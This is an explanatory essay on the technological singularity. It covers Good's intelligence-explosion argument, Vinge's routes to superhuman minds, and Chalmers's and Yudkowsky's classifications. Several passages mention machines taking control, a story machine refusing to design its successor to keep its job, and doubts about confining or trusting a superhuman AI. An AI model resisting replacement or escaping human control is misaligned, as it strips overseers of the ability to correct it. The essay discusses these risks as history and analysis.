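# The Technological Singularity: What the Threshold Is and Whether Designers Could Reach It

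## What does "the singularity" mean, and what kind of threshold is it?

The technological singularity is a supposed threshold after which self-improving machine intelligence would exceed what humans could design or predict. In the usual account, people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. That machine designs a better one, and so on, until the newest machines are so far beyond human ability that nobody can say what happens next. Mathematicians, philosophers, economists and science-fiction writers have argued over versions of this idea since the 1950s.

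News organisations now use the word freely but not very precisely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said "We're now, like, in the singularity", according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (ABC News, 2026). *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that on a podcast released on 6 December, he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". The two reports explain the word differently. ABC News describes a threshold at which the technology can improve itself. Sanders describes a turning point at which AI advances too fast for human control or comprehension, and adds that there is no agreed measurable threshold for it. A machine that improved itself slowly and by small amounts would fit ABC's description but not Sanders's.

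### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops being well behaved, for instance because its value goes to infinity. The function 1/x has one at x = 0. The relevant case for technology is a quantity that goes to infinity at a definite date. Suppose a quantity equals 1/(T − t), where t is the time in years and T is a fixed date. The quantity is 0.1 ten years before T, 1 one year before, and 365 one day before. At T itself it is undefined, because the formula divides by zero. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. Under exponential growth, by contrast, a quantity that doubles every year soon becomes enormous but is still finite on every date. Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a definite date because its doubling time keeps shrinking. In this example, each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

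In 1960 von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve like this to world population data, and it reached infinity by 2026. Growth slowed instead. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) recounts the episode as a warning in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, citing a United Nations projection that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. An infinity in such a model is best read as a sign that the model will stop applying some time before that date. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, defends these models on similar grounds, since they can fit present growth well even though they must fail later. He also complains that some critics hear "singularity", think of a literal infinity, and dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

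In a 1958 tribute to the mathematician John von Neumann, Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technology and an approaching "essential singularity in the history of the race". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, later connected the word to black holes. In a 1983 passage from *Omni* magazine, reproduced in SF Dictionary's *Singularity* entry, he likened the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Physicists use "singularity" for that centre, where their equations fail. Brand (1999), in *The Singularity*, explained the metaphor's appeal by citing Stephen Hawking's remark that the laws of science and our ability to predict both break down at such a point.

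The word "singularity" combines two ideas, runaway growth from mathematics and a region nobody can see into from astrophysics. Neither implies the other, since a curve can run to infinity on an easily computed schedule and nothing need be growing inside a hidden region. Combining the two ideas in one word has led to a good deal of later confusion.

### Chalmers's senses and Yudkowsky's schools

By 2009 Sandberg had listed nine meanings of "the singularity". One is the inflexion point at which progress stops speeding up and begins to slow, which is nearly the opposite of what most people mean. Two shorter classifications are easier to use.

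In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes loose, moderate and strict senses of the term. In the loose sense, a singularity is any period of ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences, so a series of ordinary inventions would qualify if it were disruptive enough. In the moderate sense, which Chalmers considers the core one, it is an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in intelligence as each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines.

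Chalmers adds two terms that are still used. "AI+" is artificial intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The process that is supposed to lead from AI+ to AI++ is now usually called recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds a more capable successor, which then does the same.

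In the strict sense of "singularity", speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers illustrates this with an argument from a 1996 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers, and that the designers are themselves programs with human-level ability running on the latest computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is four, so infinitely many doublings fit inside four years. Speed again follows a hyperbola, growing without limit as the four-year mark approaches.

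This is a speed explosion, which doesn't require designers to become more intelligent. If each new generation is also 10 percent more intelligent, intelligence goes to infinity within the same four years. Chalmers acknowledges that these infinities are physically impossible, since even a finite supply of energy would be enough to stop the series. But human brains are probably nowhere near the physical limits, so a process that levelled off at those limits might still quickly produce machines far more capable than people. That seems a fair reply, and it leaves the strict sense with very few defenders, so the serious disagreement is about the moderate sense.

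In a 2007 piece for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky grouped believers in the singularity into three schools and gave each a modest "core claim" and a bolder "strong claim."

The accelerating-change school, whose best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological progress speeds up further progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth, typically exponential curves that can be used to predict when a given technology will arrive. Vinge's event-horizon school holds that minds smarter than ours would make the future different in kind from anything before. Its strong claim is that such a future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a superior mind will do requires being as smart as it is. The intelligence-explosion school, whose members include Good and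 Yudkowsky himself, holds that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that this loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, with intelligence surging to superintelligence before it meets a physical limit.

Yudkowsky's best point is that the three core claims support one another, but the three strong claims can't all be true. For example, someone might predict what computers will be like in 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling in the power of computer chips, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That forecast contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, which says nobody can forecast such a period. It also contradicts the strong intelligence-explosion claim, which says progress would speed up once machines did the work, so the old curve would no longer hold.

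### Kurzweil's merger and its dates

Kurzweil, who did more than anyone except Vinge to popularise the word, uses it for a different event from Good's. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he expects AI to exceed human intelligence by the end of this decade and to become superintelligent during the 2030s. He reserves the name for a later merger, which he expects by 2045, in which people connect their brains directly to AI and multiply their intelligence a millionfold.

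People who cite 2045 as Kurzweil's date for runaway AI self-improvement are confusing his singularity with Chalmers's core sense of the term. If machines reached superintelligence in the 2030s by designing their own successors, the singularity in Chalmers's sense would be over some years before Kurzweil's began.

The dates rest on what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns, which Sandberg sets out step by step. The methods produced by one stage of progress help to create the next. As a technology succeeds, people put more resources into it, so the rate of exponential growth itself increases. When one approach runs out, as the shrinking of transistors eventually must, another takes over and the growth continues. TIME's *10 Questions for Ray Kurzweil*, an older interview, gives the usual illustration that thirty ordinary steps take you to 30, while thirty doublings take you to about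 a billion.

This fact about doubling does not pick out a date, because an exponential curve has no special point. Whatever happens to the curve in 2045 also happened, on a slightly smaller scale, in 2044. Even exponential growth whose rate also grows exponentially stays finite at every moment. In Kurzweil's account, 2045 is a threshold because of the merger and a judgement about how large a change in human beings must be to count as a singularity. In the older interview, the gain expected in the 2040s was a billionfold, a thousand times the figure he gives now, and the change was equally "singular in nature".

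Kurzweil has not changed these dates. He told Science Friday, in an interview about his 2024 book, that his forecast of a computer able to do anything a human can do by 2029 goes back to 1999. TIME recalled in 2024 that the 2045 date was in the headline of a 2011 cover story, and in September 2026 the Hungarian site itmania.hu reported, in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, that he still held to both. Some of his other dated predictions have failed. The critical chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) lists among the misses his 2009 claim that by 2024 technology would be able to return his own body to a biological age of forty. A failed prediction about ageing is weak evidence about AI, but it does count against using one family of curves to predict when everything will happen.

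### What every version has to specify

Eden and the co-editors of a 2012 volume of essays proposed a template for distinguishing these versions. As Thorstad presents it, a singularity hypothesis is a claim that a specified quantity will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will lead to a break in human history. Yudkowsky's schools fill in the template differently.

| School | What grows | How it grows | What breaks |
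|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology in general, computing above all | Along smooth, roughly exponential curves | The limits of the unaided human brain |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | The intelligence of the smartest minds | By any path that passes the human level | Human ability to foresee events |
| Intelligence explosion (Good) | The intelligence of machines | Each improvement sets off more than one other | The human lead in designing machines |

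Vinge's school doesn't fit the template well. Vinge did expect progress to speed up, but the argument about prediction requires only that some mind become smarter than ours, which could happen at a steady rate. Sandberg calls this case a "linear takeover", in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year and eventually surpasses it.

The middle part of the template is also ambiguous. Growth from 1 to 2 and then from 2 to 4 is accelerating when measured in units added, but steady when measured in percentages. Thorstad points out that exponential growth accelerates only in the first, weaker sense, and may be far too slow for an explosion. Intelligence growing at 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, compared with about 20 years if it doubled every two years. Advocates of an intelligence explosion generally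 have something faster in mind, and they need the fast growth to last until the break.

The overview of the 2012 volume at Eden Study describes two very different versions of the break, both called the singularity. In one, software minds improve themselves until they far surpass people. In the other, people use enhancement technologies to become a posthuman race. The overview places Kurzweil in the second camp.

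### Ability, feedback and prediction

Underneath the classifications lie three conditions of quite different kinds, and most uses of the word run them together.

"The singularity" can mean any of three thresholds. The first is a level of ability, reached when machines can design better machines than the best people can. This compares two designers at a given time, and in principle a contest could settle it. The second is a condition on feedback, met when each improvement leads to another at least as large. This is a property of a sequence of machines, so no test of a single machine could establish it. The third is a limit on prediction, reached when people can no longer foresee events in any useful detail. This limit depends on the forecasters as much as on the machines, since it moves if people get better at forecasting.

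The feedback condition comes from Yudkowsky's comparison with nuclear fission, where a chain reaction grows only if each splitting atom sets off, on average, more than one further split. Suppose every improvement is k times the size of the one before. If k is 0.5, the improvements add up to twice the first one. If k is 0.9, they add up to ten times the first. At k = 1 the total grows without limit, and above 1 each improvement is also larger than the last. A process can therefore achieve a lot without reaching the threshold, which people on both sides of the argument tend to forget.

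*Three types of intelligence explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, distinguishes feedback loops in which AI improves software, chip technology or chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, because a developer can train a new model much faster than a manufacturer can build a chip factory. If software improvements alone fall short of the threshold, improvements in software and chip technology together might still reach it.

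Any of these conditions could hold without the others. For example, ability could hold alone. Suppose a program designs a successor that is 10 points better, on some scale, than anything human engineers could produce. The successor designs a machine only 5 points better than itself, the next gain is 2.5 points, and so on. The machines have overtaken human designers for good, but they will never be more than 20 points ahead, and a forecaster who notices that the gains are halving can predict this limit.

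Human history may already offer an example of feedback alone. In an economic model by Michael Kremer that Sandberg reviews, a larger population contains more inventors, their inventions support a still larger population, and growth accelerates towards infinity. The process involves no machine designers, and forecasters could still make predictions while the growth lasted. Von Foerster and colleagues felt able to name the year when it would reach infinity. They were wrong because the feedback weakened, which shows that the condition can hold for a long time and then lapse.

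Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, is an example of unpredictability alone. Yudkowsky himself uses it to illustrate the event-horizon school. A weaker player cannot predict exactly where it will move, since anyone who could would play as well as it does. But Deep Blue designed no successor and started no chain of improvements. Predictability also depends on what is being predicted, since a spectator who could not guess a single move could still bet sensibly on who would win. An inability to predict each step therefore does not establish the strong claim that the future after superintelligence is *absolutely* unpredictable.

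The conditions would probably affect one another. Machines that design better than people make it possible for the feedback to run without human involvement, and strong feedback would make forecasting harder. Altman's December remarks, as reported by Sanders, nevertheless come close to proposing a way to separate them. Altman was not very confident that "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) would go well for people, and called for limits on how far AI may outstrip human intelligence, which would leave people able to follow events and "make good predictions about the future". Developers would then let improvement continue only while human forecasts still worked. They would need a way to tell how close they were to the point where forecasts fail, and tests of an AI system's design ability would not measure that, even if the system passed all of them.

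## What did I. J. Good argue?

Most later arguments about an intelligence explosion go back to a single paragraph that I. J. Good published in 1965. According to the documentary-maker James Barrat in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Good had already discussed intelligent machines with the mathematician Alan Turing during the Second World War, when both worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre.

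The fear that machines might overtake people is older still. *History of AI Risk Thought* starts with Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines could replace humans as the dominant agents on Earth. Science-fiction writers took up the idea, among them Karel Čapek in *R.U.R.* (1921) and John W. Campbell in "The Last Evolution" (1932). Turing was making the point in earnest by 1951. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) quotes him as saying that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control. Von Neumann's remark about an "essential singularity", which Ulam reported in 1958, was about the acceleration of technology in general, not intelligent machines in particular.

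Good did not claim to have had the idea first. In 1965 he found it curious that people made the point so seldom outside science fiction.

### From a book review to an "explosion"

Good's 1965 paper cites three of his earlier pieces for the idea of an intelligence explosion, and the argument developed considerably between them. The earliest is a review of a computer textbook by the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had kept an open mind on whether machines would ever "think for themselves". Good (1951), in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*, took thinking for oneself to mean handling symbols in a way that is unpredictable but useful. He argued that if any future machine could do that, then presumably machines already designed could too, given the right program and a supply of random numbers. He added that a machine would probably cross the threshold from intellectual inferior to intellectual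 superior once it could do its own programming.

This threshold concerns only ability. Good did not suggest in the review that the machine would go on to write a series of better and better programs. The test is also easier to pass than it seems. By the late 1950s compilers were turning formulas into working machine code, which had been a programmer's job, but nobody considered them intellectually superior to people.

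Good discussed machines that design better machines in a lecture at IBM in December 1958. The lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), was mostly about the perceptron, a network of artificial neurons that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped would learn to recognise shapes. Near the end, Good supposed that someone had built a good enough machine for, say, $100 million and set it to design a better one. He argued that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. People would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. Good thought the result could be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled things, so the important step was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

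Good also thought that a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was near a "critical size", the nuclear physicists' term for the amount of fuel that can sustain a chain reaction. If so, the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many. He therefore wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because partial successes would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. Programs far too limited to redesign themselves have been useful for decades, which is evidence against his idea of a critical size.

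Barrat dates the idea of an intelligence explosion to the talks that led to the 1965 paper, which began in October 1962. But the IBM lecture took place almost four years before those talks.

### The lizard, the baby and Newton

In 1962 Good edited *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology of half-formed ideas, and contributed a short essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, on how the first machine might be built. He reasoned that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of which were spent in human form. He concluded that most of the difficulty lies in building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard.

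Good used "latent" to mean the kind of capacity that becomes human intelligence when there is more of it. He was not ranking computers by what they could already do, since those of the time could play draughts and a lizard cannot. Once engineers had matched the lizard, he thought, they could probably build the equivalent of a baby at many times the expense. A further "small percentage increase in cost" would get them to the baby Newton and better. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. There would then be an explosive development in science, meaning progress far faster than ever before.

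The argument from evolution is suggestive but weak. Evolution was not directed at producing an intelligent animal, so the time it took is weak evidence of how hard each stage would be for an engineer with that goal. The step from baby to baby Newton has better support, because Newton's brain was made of much the same materials as anyone else's. But Good was guessing when he added "and better", which goes beyond every brain that has existed.

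### The argument of 1965

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reduced all this to a definition and a few inferences:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
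4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to control it.

The third step needs justification, since being better than people at design doesn't obviously mean being able to design something better than oneself. It is plausible because people designed the first machine. If that machine was the best they could do, a designer who far surpasses them should be able to improve on it.

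The fourth step is much less secure. One improvement does not guarantee an explosion, because later improvements might shrink, as in the series of halving gains described earlier, where the machines permanently overtake people and then level off. Good gave no premise about the size of the later gains, so "unquestionably" is too strong. Chalmers later reconstructed the argument and added the missing premises.

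Good came closest to such a premise in a reply to B. V. Bowden. Bowden had said on British television that building a machine only as intelligent as a person would be pointless, because people already have an easier way of producing human brains. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary abilities would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine at double the cost. If doubling the budget always produced such a gain, the explosion would be easy to believe in. But Good offered no evidence for the figure, and it covers only the first step beyond the human level.

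The definition is also stricter than the argument requires. A machine that excelled at engineering but was bad at poetry could start the same process, and in the IBM lecture Good had asked only for a machine that was "good enough". The stricter definition makes it more plausible that the machine could design a successor, but it also makes the first machine harder to build.

Good considered a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could still improve itself by acquiring new equipment until it was unrecognizable. This works if the machine cares only about keeping its job, but a machine that wanted to stay as it was would have reason to refuse the new equipment too.

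### Docility and survival

People who quote the paragraph often leave out the proviso. A collection of Good's sayings on the website organism.earth, for instance, ends the sentence at "make". Shortened this way, the sentence means that people will not need to invent anything else, but Good made this depend on controlling the machine, a problem he did not claim to have solved. His condition was that the machine be docile enough *to tell us how* to control it, which suggests that he did not expect people to work it out for themselves.

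Good's proviso is somewhat circular. Advice on control is useful only if it is honest, so people would have to trust the machine before they could control it. They would need some control at the start, perhaps from the way they had trained it, and the machine could then help them extend it. Good did not spell this out. He also left the proviso out of the paper's conclusions, where he called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention that man need make and wrote that it will "transform society in an unimaginable way".

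Accounts of the paper also tend to omit its first sentence, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good barely argued for it. He wrote that the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that it might solve the problems created by "microbes and men" as well as those the machine itself created. Barrat connects the sentence with the dangers of the time, above all the nuclear arms race, and Good too later said he wrote it during the Cold War.

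Good tried to estimate the machine's value in money. An economist, C. F. Carter, had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good called this amount a keynes and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a megakeynes, a million times as much, or £10¹⁷. He added that "the sign is uncertain", because the human race might instead become redundant. This is odd after his claim, a page or two earlier, that survival depends on building the machine soon. If the value could be hugely negative, the case for building it soon needs a further argument, such as a reason to think that waiting is more dangerous.

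### How he thought engineers would build it

The famous paragraph is only a few lines of a long technical paper that is mostly about brains, memory and meaning. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network and to use an ordinary computer for the kinds of thinking that people already knew how to write down as rules.

His main reason was that the brain does so much at once. A machine that had to know how strongly each of 30,000 words is associated with every other would have about 450 million pairs to consider, too many to look through one at a time. Good concluded that the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units working at the same time. Each artificial neuron might carry a tiny radio transmitter and receiver. Two neurons would be connected if they used nearly the same frequency, and the machine would learn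 by sharpening the tuning. He admitted that fast, reliable components might make such extreme parallelism unnecessary.

To explain how a network of this kind could remember and understand things, Good adapted a theory by the psychologist Donald Hebb. In his version, a word coming to mind corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large set of neurons that keep one another firing for about half a second. An active assembly damps down the rest of the cortex, so only one can dominate at a time. Good added the subassembly, a smaller and more tightly connected group. When an assembly tires and breaks up, some of its subassemblies stay active, typically for about ten seconds. These subassemblies and current sensory input together determine which assembly fires next.

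His best example is the mathematician A. C. Aitken, who could recite several hundred digits of pi. Suppose that Aitken's brain had one assembly for each of the ten digits. In pi, the digits 415926 are followed by 5. The 6 alone can't trigger the 5, because other digits follow a 6 elsewhere in pi. But each of the last six digits has left subassemblies behind, and these have faded to different degrees. If no run of six digits occurs twice in the part that Aitken knew, the combination of these subassemblies determines that 5 comes next.

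In Good's theory, long-term memory lies in the strengths of the connections between neurons, and two ideas are associated when their assemblies share subassemblies. He estimated that a single word might involve a thirtieth of the cortex, though he called this not much better than a guess, and each neuron would take part in many words. He thought that such a network could also make associations nobody had taught it. For example, someone who has never heard "ferry" and "fare" together can see that they are related, as "bus" and "fare" are. Good thought this happens because the brain tends to form a new assembly for a cluster of related ones, in this case "vehicle".

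He treated meaning in the same way, as the difference a statement makes to what the listener goes on to think. Let *p* be the probability that a certain assembly fires next if the listener has heard that the statement is true, and let *q* be the probability if the listener has heard that it is false. As a first approximation, the statement's meaning is the set of values of log(*p*/*q*) for every assembly and every state of mind the listener might be in. The thought of an umbrella is more likely after hearing that it is raining than after hearing that it is not, so its value is positive. For the statement that it is not raining, every value changes sign. Good also considered comparing *p* with the probability when the listener has heard nothing either way, but he rejected this as a definition of meaning because it would depend on what the listener already believed. The statement that it is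 raining still means something to a listener who already knows it, even though hearing it would change very little.

This matters to an engineer because storing meanings saves space. If each of two propositions can be worded in a hundred ways, linking every wording of one to every wording of the other takes 10,000 connections, while linking their meanings takes one. Good thought that, with the right settings and a suitable connection to the world, the network would learn meaning as a child does, through reward and punishment, so designers would not have to solve the philosophy of language first. He suggested giving it something like a robot's body to make the teaching easier. He also thought that money could partly replace ingenuity, so that a carelessly designed machine with 10¹³ components might do as well as a well-designed one with 10⁹.

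### Dates, costs and a possible ceiling

In the IBM lecture, Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", if people managed it within a century at all. That puts it between about 1972 and 1988. In the 1962 essay, he guessed 1978 for the educated Newton and its consequences. By 1965, he said only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not before the end of the century. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), he expected one within a few decades.

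Good's cost estimates also changed. The $100 million in the IBM lecture was only an illustration. In 1962 he expected the cost to be high because the human cortex has some ten billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred branches, though he thought electronic parts a million times faster than neurons might lower it. In 1965 he estimated that simulating every neuron in a brain might cost $100 billion, at ten dollars per neuron. He doubted that anyone would spend more than £100 million, about $280 million at the exchange rate of the time, and added that even this might be hard to raise without first building the machine.

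Good thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling, but he took the possibility of one seriously. He wrote in 1962 that if there was a ceiling, people might have to make do with machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for finding information. These machines would also translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but most of it would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. The main hope of an explosion in science would be specially bred human geniuses, who might then break through the machines' ceiling. Good also wondered whether a brain with too many neurons would become impossible to organise, as a business or a country can, and whether this was why genius seemed close to madness. He preferred more ordinary explanations for why human brains are not larger, including that a much larger head would make people top-heavy.

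An editorial note at the end of the essay raises a different doubt, that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress on them. Its example, psychical research, is dated, but the objection doesn't depend on it. Machines could keep becoming more intelligent while the next discovery still took just as long.

### What he got right and wrong

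Good's dates were wrong, since nobody had built an ultraintelligent machine by 1978 or by the end of the century. He was also too optimistic about hardware. He said that large computers would surely reach a billion pulses per second by 1980, but commercial processors didn't reach that speed until 2000.

Good was much more accurate about method. The leading AI systems of the 2020s are very large neural networks running on highly parallel hardware. They learn language from examples and reinforcement, and their designers did not need a finished theory of meaning. The designers also used no subassemblies or miniature radios, and drew much less on the anatomy of the brain than Good expected. In 1962 he described a disappointing fallback, a machine that translates and produces uninspired verse at high speed. That description fairly matches the chatbots of the early 2020s, but later systems have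 gone well beyond it.

Good was less accurate about the order of events. In 1965 he wrote that most of the struggle would be to build a machine with the intelligence of an ape. Three years earlier he had said a lizard. In practice, engineers had machines writing fluent prose before they could build a robot that gets around a forest as well as a lizard does. A machine is hard to place on Good's scale when it is far ahead of these animals in language but far behind them in other abilities.

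Good also worried that a chess program might beat a grandmaster merely by using an opening trap stored in its memory, which he called a hollow victory. He proposed shuffling the pieces on the back row before each game so that neither side could rely on learned openings. This would allow 1,440 essentially different starting positions. Bobby Fischer later promoted a very similar game in the 1990s.

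### "Extinction" for "survival"

In 1998 Good wrote a short biography of himself for an award from the IEEE Computer Society. His longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton, later gave a copy to Barrat. Writing in the third person, Good recalled his sentence about the survival of man and said he now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He wrote that "we are lemmings" and that international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

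Good's views changed less than Barrat suggests. Barrat had thought of Good as an optimist like Kurzweil and presents the note as a U-turn, but Good had already named extermination as a possible outcome in the IBM lecture. In 1965 he said it was uncertain whether the machine's value would be positive or negative, and in 1970 he proposed an association to deal with the dangers.

The larger change was in his view of international politics. In 1962 he wanted a single machine under United Nations control. He thought that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would presumably hold a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to join together, which might even lead to world government. By 1998 he expected rivalry between countries to drive people to build machines they could not control. But he did not take back the argument for an intelligence explosion.

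## What did Vernor Vinge add?

Vernor Vinge named the threshold the technological singularity and proposed several ways of reaching it, some of which don't require an ultraintelligent machine. Good had described a machine that designs better machines and guessed its value in pounds. Vinge doubted that people could know anything so definite about the world after such a machine.

In a 2001 interview quoted by SF Dictionary, Vinge recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He then wrote a column of about 900 words on the idea for the January 1983 issue of *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

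In the column, Vinge drew his evidence from his own trade, science fiction. He wrote that science-fiction writers could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future, because intelligences greater than ours would arrive first. He added that a writer setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. This is much better evidence of what novelists can imagine than of what engineers can build.

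Vinge knew of von Neumann's remark about an "essential singularity", but he meant something slightly different. For Vinge, a mind smarter than a human one had to cause the singularity. Without such a mind, Vinge (1993) wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

### Four routes past the human level

Vinge wrote the 1993 essay for a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor. He argued that technology was about to create entities more intelligent than people, and he listed four ways this could happen:

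1. Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman mind.
3. The connection between a person and a computer becomes so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

The first two descriptions make the machine sound conscious, but the rest of the argument requires only that it be very capable. A network that solved problems better than any person would matter just as much if it had no experiences.

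At an AI conference, Vinge (2010) called the variety of routes one of the strongest arguments for expecting the Singularity. It would be a strong argument if the routes were independent. If each had a 30 percent chance of success, the chance of all four failing would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 percent, leaving a 76 percent chance that at least one succeeded. But by Vinge's own account, three of the routes depend largely on better computer hardware. In comments from 2003, which appear in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he added that the biological route also depends on it indirectly, so a stall in hardware would set back all four.

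Vinge called the approach through networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, or IA, and thought it was very likely much easier than pure AI. IA starts with a human brain, in which evolution has already solved the hardest problems, whereas an AI project has to work out what human intelligence consists of and then build a machine that has all of it. He believed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

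Some of the projects he suggested were modest, such as mixed human-computer teams at chess tournaments, or devices that would let people use a network without sitting at a desk. Others would connect computers to the nervous system. He thought a connection carrying even 100 bits per second would be very useful to stroke patients. A connection through the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place a huge number of electrodes with great precision. He thought the Internet was moving fastest of these projects and might reach the Singularity before anything else.

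Chess was a good test of the case for IA. For some years a strong player with a computer could beat a computer alone, but the programs eventually became so good that a human partner added little. Starting from a human brain helps only while the brain supplies something the machine lacks. Large language models, the AI systems that have come closest to the threshold, belong to Vinge's first route. The Internet did contribute, though, because developers train these models on enormous amounts of text that people put online.

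Vinge had also hoped that IA would be safer, since people would take part in the change themselves, but he ended up unsure. A reviewer of the essay warned him that amplified individuals would make "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge worried that people have evolved to treat competition as deadly, whereas a mind built from scratch might be kinder. By the time of his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he saw a more practical benefit in IA, which might help researchers keep up with events as the runaway approached, even if it did nothing to slow them.

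### Faster minds and better ones

Vinge expected progress to speed up once superhuman minds were doing the work, and he argued this by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests a change by whether the animals that have it live or die. People can test ideas faster by simulating the results in their heads. A species may need thousands of generations to grow thicker fur, but a person who foresees a cold winter can make a coat by autumn. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would make the future as radically different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

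Trials in a model can replace trials in the world, but the model has to be accurate, and checking that takes experiments. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of how much AI development the company has handed over to its models, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark point out that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours that merely runs faster. If it ran a million times faster, it would experience eleven and a half days in one second of our time, and about 19,000 years in a week. He guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. (He also doubted that people could keep a superhuman mind safely confined.)

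"Strong superhumanity" means a better quality of mind, though Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what this would be like. He illustrated the difference by imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed. Even a thousand years of a dog's life would presumably not add up to any human insight, because the dog lacks the abilities that such an insight requires, and more time doesn't supply them. Vinge complained that most speculation about superintelligence is about the weak kind. He thought the best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind.

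The dog example works less well for people because a dog, even a sped-up one, would never study its own brain. A group of human-level scientists running a million times faster than normal could fit thousands of years of such study into a week, and might learn to build better minds. In Chalmers's terms, a speed explosion could then set off an intelligence explosion. Vinge partly allowed for this by adding that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

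### Why prediction would fail

Vinge expected prediction to fail mainly because people would no longer be doing the inventing. An engineer can reasonably guess what other engineers will try next because they think in similar ways. That method stops working when the inventor is much more intelligent than the forecaster.

His second reason depends on strong superhumanity. He expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate far faster than speech or writing allows, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to grow or shrink to suit the problem. Our ideas about the self, and about good and evil, assume separate and fairly stable minds that exchange a little information by talking. Vinge thought the new era would be too different to fit those ideas. He thought even a person who became immortal would have to keep growing to avoid becoming like a "repeating tape loop", and might eventually have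 little fellow feeling with the person they once were.

These are predictions, and Vinge made others. He expected plenty of jobs to remain for minds of about human ability, and in 2010 he suggested that machines should welcome ordinary humans as an "all-purpose backup" in case of disaster. So he can't have thought the future was absolutely unpredictable, the strong claim that Yudkowsky attributed to Vinge's school. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), Vinge wrote that later events are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm", but in 2005 he had said only that they would be "intrinsically less knowable". The milder claim is much easier to defend, since people can reason about things they can't picture.

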